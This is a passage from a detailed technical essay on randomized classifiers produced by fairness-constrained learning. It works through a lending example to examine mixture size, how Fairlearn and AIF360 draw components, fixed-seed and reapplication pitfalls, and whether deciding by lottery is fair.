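The cycle repeats for as long as the algorithm runs. Whenever the lender stops it, the latest classifier has a gap of either 20 points or 10 points. But each cycle contains h₁ once and h₂ twice, so the average over many rounds has weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and a gap of zero. One round of h₁ raises the penalty twice as much as one round of h₂ lowers it, so the penalty stays near 0.2 only if h₂ comes up twice as often. The running scores in the real algorithm add up in the same way.

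Cotter and colleagues give a geometric example of the same problem. A trainer picks a point in a rectangle, and three constraints confine the acceptable points to a triangle inside it. With the error function they use, the trainer's best choice is always one of the rectangle's four corners, whatever the penalties for violating the constraints, and all four corners lie outside the triangle. If each player must make a single fixed choice, the game has no equilibrium, and more rounds of training will not produce one. An equilibrium exists if the trainer can choose a mixture.

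When the multiplier is exactly 0.2, h₁ and h₂ both have a total of 0.14. h₂ makes 6 points more errors than h₁, but it moves the gap by 30 points, which lowers the penalty by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. Agarwal and colleagues show that, at the exact solution, every classifier in the mixture is a best response to the final multipliers, meaning that it has the lowest possible total. The mixture's total is a weighted average of its classifiers' totals and is itself the lowest possible, so if one classifier were above that minimum, another would have to be below it, which is impossible.

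In practice the algorithm stops a little early, so the tie is only approximate. If the mixture's total is within ν of the minimum, the total for a component with weight w can be at most ν/w above that minimum. With ν = 0.01, a component with weight 1/3 could be up to 0.03 worse than the best response.

A good single classifier may exist even when the algorithm returns a mixture. Suppose the base learner's family also contained a classifier h₃ with a gap of zero and an error rate of 0.15. Many lenders would prefer it to the mixture, since it is only one percentage point less accurate and involves no chance. But the base learner would never return h₃, because h₁ has a lower total at any penalty below 0.25 and h₂ has a lower total at any penalty above 0.1. Whatever the penalty, the base learner can only return classifiers on the lower edge of the shape in the graph, and h₃ lies just above that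 edge.

A lender also can't rely on averaging the models themselves, for example by averaging the coefficients of two logistic regressions. Cotter and colleagues point out that this would work if the error rate and the constraints were convex functions of the coefficients, meaning that their value at an average is never above the average of their values. Acceptance rates are not convex in the coefficients, so a model with averaged coefficients can have a quite different gap from the mixture.

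### How many classifiers does a mixture need?

An average over all rounds could contain hundreds of classifiers, but a good mixture needs very few. Cotter and colleagues proved that m + 1 components are enough for m constraints. They also showed how to find them after training:

1. Record the error rate and the constraint values of the classifier from each round.
2. Treat the weights as unknowns and look for the weights that give the lowest error while keeping every constraint within its tolerance.
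3. Keep the classifiers with a weight above zero and discard the rest.

The second step is a linear program, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly, and it requires no further training. The result is at least as good on the training data as the plain average, because weighting all rounds equally is one of the possible solutions.

The limit of m + 1 comes from counting equations. With 100 rounds there are 100 unknown weights, and a corner solution of the linear program has to satisfy 100 conditions exactly. One condition is that the weights add up to 1, and at most m are fairness constraints that sit exactly at their limits. The rest each set one weight to zero, so at most m + 1 weights can be above zero. In the example, the equations w₁ + w₂ = 1 and 0.2w₁ − 0.1w₂ = 0 fix the two weights. Adding a third component would only raise the error rate. A mixture that gives 10% of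 the weight to refusing everyone, 30% to h₁ and 60% to h₂ still has a gap of zero, but its error rate is 0.156.

Often fewer than m + 1 components are enough. With two groups, the four inequalities for demographic parity all limit the same number, the gap, so two components are enough. Equalized odds with two groups limits two numbers, the difference in true-positive rates and the difference in false-positive rates, so three are enough.

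Experiments have produced mixtures of about this size. In the census experiment that cut 100 models to 3, Cotter and colleagues imposed four constraints, so the theorem allowed up to 5. In another experiment, they trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits from four differently corrupted sets of images, aiming to minimise the highest of the four error rates. The linear program kept one model out of 100. Its test error was between 1.62% and 1.67% on the four sets, compared with 1.96% to 2.15% for the average of all 100. The chosen network made almost no errors on any of the training sets, which probably explains why a mixture was unnecessary.

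These are only two experiments, and the second does not involve groups of people, but shrinking the mixture matters a great deal for large models. *FIFA* (2022), which adapts the reduction to data where some outcomes are rare, points out that the exponentiated-gradient version has to store all its intermediate models to make predictions. Practitioners working with large models therefore tend to prefer the grid-search version, which returns a single classifier. Cotter and colleagues thought a mixture of thousands of neural networks would probably be too unwieldy to use, and *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), a longer follow-up, lists the shrinking step first among its contributions.

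### When is chance really necessary?

Without a fairness constraint, randomizing cannot improve accuracy, because a mixture is never more accurate than its best component. With a constraint, randomizing sometimes helps, even if the lender may use any rule, including one that looks at the applicant's group. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives a very small example, which is scaled up to 800 applicants below.

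| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, record x₁ | 300 | 100 |
| Group 2, record x₁ | 100 | 100 |
| Group 2, record x₂ | 0 | 200 |

All 400 people in group 1 have the same record, so a deterministic classifier must accept all of them or none. Under demographic parity, it must then make the same decision for everyone in group 2. Accepting everyone and refusing everyone each produce 400 errors, so the lowest possible error rate is 1/2.

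A randomised classifier can accept each member of group 1 with probability 1/2. In group 2 it accepts everyone with record x₁ and refuses everyone with record x₂. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 50%. On average the classifier makes 200 errors in group 1 and 100 in group 2, an error rate of 3/8.

The advantage comes entirely from the 400 identical records. Suppose the lender also recorded whether each application number was odd or even, and this had nothing to do with repayment. It could accept the even numbers in group 1 and refuse the odd ones. The acceptance rates and the error rate would be the same as before, and there would be no random draw. (Whether that is any fairer to the people with odd numbers is a separate matter.)

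Agarwal and Deshpande also worked out the best possible rule for demographic parity in general. The lender sorts each group's records by probability of repayment and accepts the same share r of each group, starting from the top. If r falls in the middle of a block of people with the same probability, the lender draws lots within that block, so it needs a draw in at most one block per group. They proved that the best r can always be at the edge of a block in at least one group, so with two groups, at most one of them needs a draw. In the example, r is 50%, which is the edge of group 2's first block.

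Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, proved a similar result for any performance measure that never gets worse when the classifier corrects a mistake. Under such a measure, the lender can use a single cut-off and do as well as any randomised rule. The lender accepts everyone above the cut-off, refuses everyone below it and draws lots only for people exactly on it. The result concerns performance on the whole population and does not cover constraints that compare groups.

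The form of the randomness does affect how many people's outcomes depend on chance, though. Mixing two fixed cut-offs, such as 20 and 40 on a 100-point scale, can also give an optimal rule, but it leaves everyone who scores between 20 and 40 to chance. With a single cut-off and a random draw for ties, only people with that exact score depend on chance. They could still be a tenth of all applicants or more if the score has ten levels, but there may be hardly any of them if it is finely graded.

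Randomisation can be unnecessary when no noticeable share of people have exactly the same probability of repayment. Agarwal and Deshpande cite earlier work by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who showed under an assumption of this kind that the best rule satisfying demographic parity uses one fixed cut-off per group.

A lender that may not use the group when deciding has a comparable option. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* derives the best rule for this case. For demographic parity, the rule gives each possible answer i an adjusted score:

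scoreᵢ(x) = P(Y = i | x) + Σₐ λᵢₐ × (1 − P(a | x)/P(a))

The first term is the probability that answer i is correct for someone with features x. The second raises or lowers the score if those features are more common in one group than in the population as a whole. The λs are the Lagrange multipliers on the fairness constraints, with signs chosen to fit this formula. The rule picks the answer with the highest score and chooses at random only to break ties.

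The paper's post-processing method uses a smoothed version of this rule, in which a setting τ controls how random the answers are. With two possible answers and τ = 0.01, an applicant whose scores differ by 0.05 gets the lower-scoring answer less than 1% of the time, while one whose scores differ by 0.01 gets it 27% of the time. The paper describes the result as nearly deterministic when τ is small, and a user can remove the remaining randomness by always taking the higher-scoring answer.

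### Equalized odds and the method of Hardt and colleagues

Ties are more common under equalized odds. If the lender's scores predict repayment better in one group than in the other, the lender may have to make its decisions for the first group less accurate than they could be, which it can't do with a single cut-off. Under the final weights on the fairness constraints, yes and no can then carry the same penalty for every member of that group, so a rule that uses chance only to break ties may use it for a great many people.

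This is why the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues sometimes chooses at random between two cut-offs. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the method works when the model gives only a yes or a no, without a score. The method changes each answer with a probability that depends on the answer and the applicant's group, and uses a linear program to find the most accurate set of probabilities.

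The lender's first classifier, with 200 applicants, had a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 30% in group 1, and 60% and 10% in group 2. In each group, a deterministic correction can keep the classifier's answers, reverse them, accept everyone or refuse everyone. Both rates become equal across the groups only if the correction accepts all 200 applicants or refuses them all, and either choice gives an error rate of 50%.

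Solving the linear program for these numbers gives a much better result. The lender turns each yes into a no with probability 1/6 in group 1, and each no into a yes with probability 1/6 in group 2. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 66.7% and a false-positive rate of 25%. The error rate is about 29%, up from 23% without the constraint. On average, 10 of the 60 people accepted in group 1 lose their loans, and about 12 of the 70 refused in group 2 gain one. The outcome now depends on chance for 130 of the 200 applicants.

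### Why the reduction can use more chance than it needs

The theorems about nearly deterministic rules assume that the lender knows everyone's probability of repayment and can use any rule. The reduction can only use classifiers from the base learner's family, such as rules that add up points for each feature and apply a cut-off, so a tie means something different in the reduction.

With a penalty weight of 0.2, h₁ and h₂ have the same total over all 1,000 applicants. But for most of the 200 people on whom they disagree, one answer probably adds less to the total than the other. A lender with complete freedom could go through these people's records, choose that answer each time and get a total below 0.14. If the family contains no classifier that does this, the reduction can only mix the ones it has, and the decisions for 20% of applicants depend on the random draw even if no two of them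 have identical records.

With a more flexible base learner, fewer people's decisions should therefore depend on the random choice of classifier. The neural network that needed no mixing in the digit experiment fits this explanation, but it is a single case. A flexible model can also fit its training data so closely that it looks fair on those records but has a large gap between groups among new applicants.

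## What happens when a mixture makes the decisions?

A mixture has a gap of zero only on average over its random draws, so its results in practice depend on how often the lender draws. In the example with two classifiers, h₁ has a gap of +0.20 and a weight of 1/3, and h₂ has a gap of −0.10 and a weight of 2/3. Suppose 1,000 people apply each week, half from each group. The lender could draw a classifier for every applicant, draw one each Monday and use it all week, or draw one at the start and use it permanently.

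### How often to draw

If the lender draws a classifier for each applicant, the gap in a given week is close to zero but rarely exactly zero. The draw affects the outcome for 200 of the 1,000 people, and each of these outcomes has a variance of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The standard deviation of the gap is therefore √(200 × 2/9)/500, or about 1.3 percentage points, so the gap is within 2.7 points of zero in roughly 95% of weeks. Weekly changes in the mix of applicants add to this variation. The number of loans also varies, usually between 287 and 313, so a lender with money for exactly 300 needs some slack.

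With one draw per week, the gap is +20 points in about a third of weeks and −10 points in the rest. These gaps average out to zero, but slowly, because each week adds only one draw. The average would take more than two years of weekly draws to get as close to zero as it does in one week of individual draws.

If the lender makes a permanent draw, it uses either h₁ or h₂ for every applicant, and the gap stays at +20 or −10 points for as long as it keeps that classifier. Before the draw, the average chance of a loan was 30% in both groups, but someone who applies a year later is judged only by the classifier that was drawn. If hundreds of lenders each made their own permanent draw, the gap across all of them would be close to zero, but each lender would still have a large gap.

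| | Draw for each applicant | Draw for each week | Permanent draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in one week | Usually within 2.7 points of zero | +20 or −10 points | +20 or −10 points |
| Average gap over a year | Usually within 0.4 points of zero | Usually within 4 points of zero | +20 or −10 points |
| Same record twice in one week | Answers may differ | Same answer | Same answer |
| Same record in different weeks | Answers may differ | Answers may differ | Same answer |

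The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues limits the mixture's average rates, which don't depend on how often the lender draws a classifier. But the decisions in a particular week will be close to those averages only if the lender draws separately for each applicant. Drawing less often makes decisions more consistent between applicants but reduces parity between groups.

### Who depends on the draw?

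The frequency of the draw doesn't change who is exposed to it, which is still the 200 applicants on whom h₁ and h₂ disagree. The two classifiers' acceptance rates do not fully determine how these 200 divide between the groups. One possible division is:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers accept | 110 | 90 |
| Only h₁ accepts (probability 1/3) | 90 | 10 |
| Only h₂ accepts (probability 2/3) | 15 | 85 |
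| Both classifiers refuse | 285 | 315 |

On average, group 1 gets 110 + 30 + 10 = 150 loans, and group 2 gets 90 + 3.3 + 56.7 = 150. Group 1 has more people who are certain to get a loan. But among applicants whose outcome depends on chance, most in group 1 have a one-in-three chance of a loan, compared with two in three for most in group 2.

An applicant cannot tell from a refusal which row of the table she is in. Someone refused despite a 2/3 chance of acceptance gets the same "no" as someone whom both classifiers refuse.

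### What Fairlearn and AIF360 do

After training, Fairlearn stores the mixture's components in a list called predictors_ and their weights in a list called weights_. According to Fairlearn's documentation, the predict function uses those weights to pick a component at random for each row of data, so different applicants can get different components. A lender that wants to draw one component and use it for a week, or permanently, has to write that step itself.

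Fairlearn's code produces the same probabilities in a different way. In an older version of `exponentiated_gradient.py`, `predict` runs all the components on each applicant and adds up the weights of those that accept, which gives f(x). It then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and accepts the applicant if f(x) is at least u. Fairlearn's migration guide for version 0.3 shows the same comparison.

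For a single decision, comparing f(x) with a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 is equivalent to drawing a component. An applicant with f(x) = 1/3 gets a loan if u is at most 1/3, which happens a third of the time. But the code never selects a component, so if she is refused, no single classifier made that decision.

The shortcut also takes extra computing time, because every decision requires running every component. By default, Fairlearn trains for at most 50 rounds. After each round it solves a linear program for the best weights on the classifiers found so far, and uses those weights if they come closer to an equilibrium than the plain average does. Many components can therefore end up with a weight of zero. The older code still runs them, although a lender could delete them without changing anyone's probability.

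According to AIF360's example notebook, its version of the algorithm is a wrapper around Fairlearn's. Fairlearn's current predict function has an optional random_state argument, which lets the user seed the draws. AIF360's has no such argument, and the notebook instead sets a seed for the whole program.

AIF360 also has a function called predict_proba, whose name could mislead a loan officer. In most machine-learning software, a function with this name estimates the probability of an outcome such as repayment. In AIF360 it returns the acceptance probability, so an applicant with a value of 1/3 may have a much higher chance of repaying.

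Separate calls can also make an evaluation inconsistent. The notebook tests a mixture on census data and reports an accuracy of 83.4% and equalized-odds errors of 0.024 for sex and 0.025 for race. It makes new predictions for each figure, so the three figures describe three different sets of decisions about the same people. The effect is small with thousands of test records but could be large with a few dozen people in a group. A lender can avoid the problem by saving one set of decisions, or by averaging f(x) over each group, which needs no random draw.

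### How a fixed seed can undo the mixture

Fixing a seed is useful in experiments but risky when a mixture makes live decisions. The two problems below arise when software compares f(x) with one random number per row and restarts the random sequence at every call. A developer could easily set this up by accident, because Fairlearn's documentation recommends passing an integer as random_state to get reproducible output across calls.

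If the lender's website scores each person as soon as she applies, always with the same seed, every call restarts the random sequence and every applicant gets the same first number. The mixture then becomes a single cut-off on f(x). NumPy, the numerical library behind this code, first produces 0.19 with the seed 1234, 0.37 with 42 and 0.70 with 123, all of which developers commonly use as seeds.

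| Seed | Number for every applicant | Who gets a loan | Loans per 1,000 applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 0.19 | Anyone whom h₁ or h₂ accepts | 400 | +6 points |
| 42 | 0.37 | Anyone whom h₂ accepts | 300 | −10 points |
| 123 | 0.70 | Only people whom both accept | 200 | +4 points |

The gaps for 1234 and 123 depend on the division of applicants assumed above. The mixture makes 300 loans on average, so seed 1234 would raise the number by a third and seed 123 would cut it by a third. None of the three seeds gives a gap of zero. Two of them produce a rule that is neither h₁ nor h₂ and that training never evaluated. The lender may not notice, because its tests on a large file of past applicants would have shown a gap near zero.

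Scoring applicants in a batch avoids this problem but creates another. Each row now gets its own number, but with a fixed seed the numbers are the same in every batch. With the seed 42, the first five rows always get these results:

| Row | Number | Applicant with f(x) = 1/3 | Applicant with f(x) = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Refused | Accepted |
| 2 | 0.95 | Refused | Refused |
| 3 | 0.73 | Refused | Refused |
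| 4 | 0.60 | Refused | Accepted |
| 5 | 0.16 | Accepted | Accepted |

In this example, any applicant whose outcome is uncertain will always be refused a loan in row 2 but can get one in row 5. If one person withdraws, everyone below her moves up a row, and some of their decisions change. An employee who knows the seed could decide who gets a loan by reordering the file.

If the order of the rows is unrelated to the applicants, the gap in a large batch will still be close to zero. But files are usually ordered by something, such as branch, postcode or time of application. If one group tends to appear in the same positions every day, any advantage or disadvantage from those positions doesn't average out over time.

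The fix is to create one random number generator when the service starts and use it for every call. Fairlearn's random_state argument accepts a generator as well as an integer. The service also has to use a new seed each time it restarts. To reproduce a decision later, the lender can store the number it drew for that applicant.

A developer can check for the first problem in a few minutes. She picks a record whose acceptance probability is well away from 0 and 1, then scores it a hundred times in separate calls. If all the answers match, the lender's system is no longer drawing a classifier at random for each call.

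### Applying again

Even when the random draw is done correctly, people can improve their chances by reapplying. An applicant with an acceptance probability of 1/3 who applies five times, with an unchanged record and a new draw each time, has a probability of 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%, of being accepted at least once.

If everyone the lender refuses keeps applying, the gap between the groups comes back. The table uses the earlier division of applicants and assumes each person stops applying after one acceptance.

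| Applications allowed | Chance of a loan if f(x) = 1/3 | Chance of a loan if f(x) = 2/3 | Loans per 1,000 people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 300 | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 89% | 344 | +0.4 points |
| 3 | 70% | 96% | 367 | +1.8 points |
| 5 | 87% | 99.6% | 386 | +4.0 points |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 400 | +6.0 points |

Extra attempts help people with low probabilities the most, and in this example those people are mainly in group 1. The effect is larger if one group is more persistent. If members of group 1 apply up to five times and members of group 2 only once, the acceptance rates are 40.6% and 30%, which restores more than half of the original 20-point gap. A lender that counts applications instead of people would miss this, because each application still has the probability the mixture assigned to it.

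Applying again is also normal. Dudík and colleagues report that after an automatic refusal, an applicant can only get a manual review, which is rare, or resubmit the application. Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions* notes that in the United States, a lender's check of an applicant's credit history can lower her credit score by up to five points. This discourages some people from reapplying and may also change f(x) for those who do. For decisions that involve no such check, another attempt may take only a few minutes.

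Software can resubmit a rejected case far more often than a person can. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a spam filter that rejects spam 99% of the time. If the filter decides at random, a spammer can send hundreds of copies of an email and expect some to arrive. With a 1% chance for each copy, 300 copies give a 95% chance that at least one gets through. The attack fails if the filter always accepts the same 1% of spam emails and rejects the rest, because every copy of a rejected email is rejected too.

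To stop applicants from reapplying until they get a favorable draw, the lender can store each person's random number u and reuse it whenever she applies. An applicant with u = 0.5 and f(x) = 1/3 is then refused however many times she resubmits the same record. If she pays off a debt and f(x) rises to 2/3, she gets the loan. Storing the refusal instead of u would be a mistake, because her improved record would then make no difference.

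The lender could instead store a component, so that each person always faces the same classifier. This also stops repeated attempts, but it can reject a previously accepted applicant after her acceptance probability rises. Suppose an applicant drew h₁ and got a loan when only h₁ would accept her, and her record later changes so that only h₂ would. Her acceptance probability has risen from 1/3 to 2/3, but her next application fails because she still faces h₁. With a stored u this can't happen, since anyone who passed at 1/3 also passes at 2/3.

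Either way, the lender has to link the stored draw to the person rather than to her exact record. Otherwise she could get a new draw by asking for $10,001 instead of $10,000. Cotter and colleagues describe the same trick for spam, where the sender changes only the spaces in a message. They point out that even a deterministic filter may not stop this if it gives very different answers to nearly identical emails. Hashing, which computes a fixed "random" number from the features, is known to have this weakness. Banks can store draws by person because they usually verify who their applicants are. A spam filter can't do this reliably, because a sender can open new accounts.

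A limit on reapplication is simpler, and it need not be strict. In the table, a second attempt adds less than half a point to the gap, although it adds 44 loans. The lender could allow a new draw only after some months, and accept applications before then only from people whose circumstances have changed. People who know that trying again might work would still have an advantage, so remembering the draw is probably better where the lender can identify its applicants.

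### Has anyone used one for real decisions?

There seems to be no public account of a lender, employer or court using such a mixture to make live decisions about people. Some may use one privately, since companies rarely publish the details of their decision systems. The risks described here therefore come from arithmetic and from reading code, and nobody has published data on how applicants behave when a refusal might be due to chance.

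The closest example to commercial use is a study by Dudík and colleagues, some of whom worked at the accounting firm EY. They reported results for only one of Fairlearn's two reduction algorithms, grid search, which avoids mixtures. They selected one of its classifiers and named two others as possible candidates for deployment, but did not report that a lender used any of them.

Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions* repeats the exercise on public data about 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, with an artificial feature added to recreate the disparity. This time the algorithm returns a mixture, but the mixture never makes a decision. The example warns that regulation or technical restrictions may make randomness undesirable and that several inner models are harder to interpret. It then selects a single component to use instead. It makes this choice using the same test data it reports results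 on, so the reported disparity is probably lower than the component would show on new applicants.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* page lists as a limitation that the method can give different predictions for identical inputs, which is a problem where decisions must be consistent. Cotter and colleagues at Google wrote that some practitioners object to randomised classifiers on ethical grounds, while others find them hard to debug, test and visualise, or do not want the extra complexity in production.

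## Is it unfair to treat identical applicants differently by chance?

Two people with the same record apply to the lender on the same day, and h₁ and h₂ disagree about them. If the lender draws a classifier separately for each applicant, the probability that exactly one of them gets a loan is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or about 44%. The objection is that like cases deserve like treatment, and a lender that can't name any difference between two applicants has no good reason to treat them differently. Drawing one classifier a week would give both the same answer, but people with identical records who apply in different weeks could still get different answers.

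### Equal chances

Under Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness, treating identical applicants differently by chance is not unfair, because the definition limits differences in similar applicants' acceptance probabilities, not in their outcomes. Identical applicants have the same acceptance probability f(x), so every mixture satisfies the definition for them. Every deterministic classifier does too, so this doesn't count in the mixture's favour. The definition can distinguish the two kinds of classifier only when applicants are similar but not identical.

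A mixture does somewhat better than a single classifier at treating similar applicants similarly. Suppose the lender uses h₁ with probability 1/3 and h₂ with probability 2/3, and two applicants fall just on either side of h₁'s cut-off but get the same decision from h₂. Their acceptance probabilities differ by 1/3, whereas they would differ by 1 if the lender used h₁ alone. If the applicants fall on either side of h₂'s cut-off instead, the mixture's difference is 2/3. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, recommended random ensembles of classifiers partly for this smoothing effect. However, these differences stay the same size however close the two applicants are, so a mixture of a few classifiers still violates any requirement that the difference shrink towards zero as applicants become more similar.

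In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) studied how to meet such a limit when applicants can spend money or effort to improve their features. They proved that a fixed cut-off always violates individual fairness, under a condition on how the score responds to the features. A random cut-off can satisfy it if its probability density never exceeds M/C, where M is the largest permitted change in acceptance probability per unit of distance and C is the steepest slope of the score. This rules out a mixture of two or three cut-offs, because no single cut-off can have a positive probability. Spreading the cut-off over a continuous range exposes many people to chance. If one extra point on a 100-point score may change the acceptance probability by at most 2 percentage points, the cut-off has to vary over at least 50 points, and the decision for everyone who scores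 in that range depends on the draw.

### Equal claims

A different defence comes from philosophers such as George Sher and Ben Saunders, who argue that a fair lottery respects people's equal claims to something that not everyone can have. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this view. A person may have a claim to a good because she needs it, merits it or was promised it, and a decision-maker should satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. If qualification is the basis of the claim, equally qualified people should have equal chances. On this view, always picking the people with the best scores gives too little to those who merely look riskier.

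Such a lottery can select almost as many qualified people as picking the top scorers does. Jain and colleagues used synthetic data modelled on real hospital records to simulate a hospital choosing among 1,000 patients for a care programme. They counted a patient as qualified if she would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the coming year. With 500 places, their partial lottery gives 375 to the patients with the highest scores and draws lots for the other 125 among the next 250 patients. When 55% of patients qualified, 88.5% of the places went to qualified patients, compared with about 90% when the hospital took the top 500. With 250 places, the difference was less than one percentage point.

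The lender's mixture differs from the hospital's lottery because the hospital has to turn some qualified patients away, while a lender can often make one more good loan. A court deciding on bail isn't rationing anything. When nothing is scarce, equal claims are a reason to say yes to both people rather than draw lots between them.

The odds are also a problem. Let a be the number of repayers among the 100 people with a 1/3 chance of a loan, whom only h₁ accepts, and b the number among the 100 with a 2/3 chance, whom only h₂ accepts. Then h₁ classifies a + (100 − b) of these 200 people correctly. This number is 130, so a − b = 30, and the group with the worse odds repays 30 percentage points more often. If a claim to a loan rests on ability to repay, the mixture gives the better odds to the wrong group. On average it misclassifies 1/3 × 70 + 2/3 × 130 = 110 of the 200, while a fair coin would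 misclassify 100.

A lender committed to demographic parity can answer that an applicant's claim to a loan doesn't depend only on repayment, especially if past injustice shaped the records. The uneven odds close the gap, whereas a fair coin would leave it at 5 points under the division of applicants assumed earlier. This answer is reasonable, but it defends the draw as a means to group parity rather than as a way of respecting equal claims. The odds also don't follow group membership exactly, since ten members of group 2, the group the correction should help, are among those with a 1/3 chance.

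### Is a fixed classifier any less arbitrary?

A lender that uses one fixed classifier gives identical applicants the same answer, but another, equally good classifier might have given both the opposite answer. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, where several models perform about equally well but disagree about individuals. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and distinguishes deliberate randomness from uncontrolled arbitrariness, such as the effect of a random seed on training. The classifiers in a mixture are not a standard case of multiplicity, because h₂ is clearly less accurate than h₁, and the two score equally only after the algorithm adds a penalty for unfairness.

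Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured the uncontrolled kind of arbitrariness by training 101 models on random resamples of the same data. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models agree about a person. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. (For an applicant on whom h₁ and h₂ disagree, the equivalent figure is 5/9, or 0.56.) On the COMPAS data, using random forests with no fairness constraint, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. For that quarter, a single fixed model's decision depends on luck about as much as a draw from the lender's mixture does, but the luck enters only once, unseen, during training.

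Fairness corrections can make predictions depend more on chance. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained ten random forests to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed, and then applied several corrections, including the reduction. The uncorrected forests mostly gave the same predictions. After correction, about half the students still got consistent predictions, but for about 20% the prediction was close to a coin toss across seeds.

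The usual measures of fairness and accuracy did not reveal how much the models disagreed. On data from Brazilian college entrance exams, the corrections lowered the average difference in true-positive and false-positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Loosening the fairness constraint hardly changed how much the models disagreed. One of the other correction methods produced models that agreed on 90% of cases, so this much disagreement isn't inevitable.

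A fairness constraint can increase disagreement among equally accurate classifiers, even though it removes candidates. Long and colleagues give an example in which each classifier uses a single cut-off. Without the constraint, one cut-off is the most accurate, with an equalized-odds difference of 0.15. A limit of 0.10 rules it out, and the best remaining choices are two equally accurate cut-offs that accept different people. They also proved that equal accuracy across groups puts no useful limit on disagreement. For instance, 20 models can each have a 5% error rate in every group and make their mistakes on different people, so that everyone gets a conflicting answer from at least one of them.

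This experiment compared retrained models, not repeated draws from one mixture, so chance in training adds to chance in the draw. An applicant with an acceptance probability of 1/3 might have had a probability of 0 or 1 if the lender had trained with another seed. Hidden arbitrariness can therefore remain alongside the mixture's open draw. Averaging models can reduce it. When Long and colleagues averaged 30 corrected models on the exam data, or 17 on the student data, the variation fell to the level of the uncorrected forests. The averages still met the fairness target in these tests, but they aren't guaranteed to do so elsewhere.

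Not everyone thinks choosing one good model over another wrongs anybody. As Jain and colleagues explain, the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, and an accurate model does serve them. A court may use the word "arbitrary" differently. Creel and Hellman worry about scale. One employer with odd criteria does little harm, because a rejected candidate can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same model, the same people are rejected everywhere. Creel and Hellman suggest choosing at random among the good models, so that different employers turn away different people.

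In the lender's example, someone whom only h₁ accepts gets no loan from ten lenders that all use h₂. If all ten use the mixture and draw independently, her chance of at least one loan is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%. But the 600 people whom both classifiers refuse still get no loan from any of the ten. Jain and colleagues found the same limit in their hospital simulations, where they sampled hundreds of near-equal models in several ways. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of the models. Independent draws also undo some of the parity. About 42.7% of group 1 and 37.0% of group 2 would get at least one offer from the ten lenders, although each lender's own gap averages zero.

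Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compare a random ensemble to a court that assigns cases to judges at random. The judges differ, but every defendant has the same chance of facing each one. The comparison works best if each judge would be acceptable alone, and not every classifier in an ensemble would be. In one of their own examples, a fair coin decides between a classifier that accepts all women and no men and one that accepts all men and no women. They count this as equal treatment because a person's sex doesn't affect their chance of being accepted. Yet every refusal would come from a rule that uses only sex, and few people would accept a court with two judges who decided cases that way.

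### Do the components disagree about the hard cases?

A random draw is easier to defend if the lender can't tell which answer is right. Some evidence suggests that disagreement between models identifies such cases. On the Adult income data, Cooper and colleagues found an error rate of almost 40% among people whose self-consistency was below 0.75, compared with 8% among everyone else and 17% for a typical single model on all the data. Guessing would give 50%. The pattern is similar in the lender's example, where h₁ is wrong about 35% of the 200 disputed applicants and about 4% of the other 800.

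But the 101 models were all trained for the same objective on slightly different data, whereas the reduction's components are trained for different objectives, because the Lagrange multipliers change between rounds. This matters little when the multipliers are small. In the worked round, with net multipliers of 0.1 and −0.1, the old and new classifiers would disagree only about people whose chance of repayment is between 40% and 60%, whose outcomes are hard to predict. But large multipliers can produce a component that refuses everyone in group 1, including people who are almost certain to repay. Choosing at random between that component and a more ordinary one would mean ignoring information the lender has.

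Disagreement can reach beyond close calls even without such extreme components. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, considered every possible set of yes-or-no answers whose accuracy is within a given tolerance of the best achievable. They proved that, in a large dataset, the share of these sets in which a person's answer differs from the best model's answer is

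1 / (1 + exp(C × |2p − 1|)),

where p is the person's true probability of a positive outcome. C depends on the data and falls as the tolerance rises. At p = 0.5 the share is one half. If C is 10, it is 12% for someone with p = 0.6 and practically zero at p = 0.9. If C is 5, the figures are 27% and about 2%.

On the German Credit data, a tolerance of 2 percentage points changed 12% of answers on average, and people with p anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 had a noticeable chance of a different answer. The lender's h₂ is 6 points less accurate than h₁, a gap large enough to allow many disagreements about fairly clear cases. Real training methods can produce only a small fraction of the sets that the formula covers, so the figures describe what is possible more than what a lender should expect.

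A lender can check its own mixture by comparing the error rate on records where its component classifiers disagree with the error rate on the rest. If the two rates are similar, uncertainty doesn't explain the disagreement and can't justify choosing between the classifiers at random.

### Does one group bear more of the chance?

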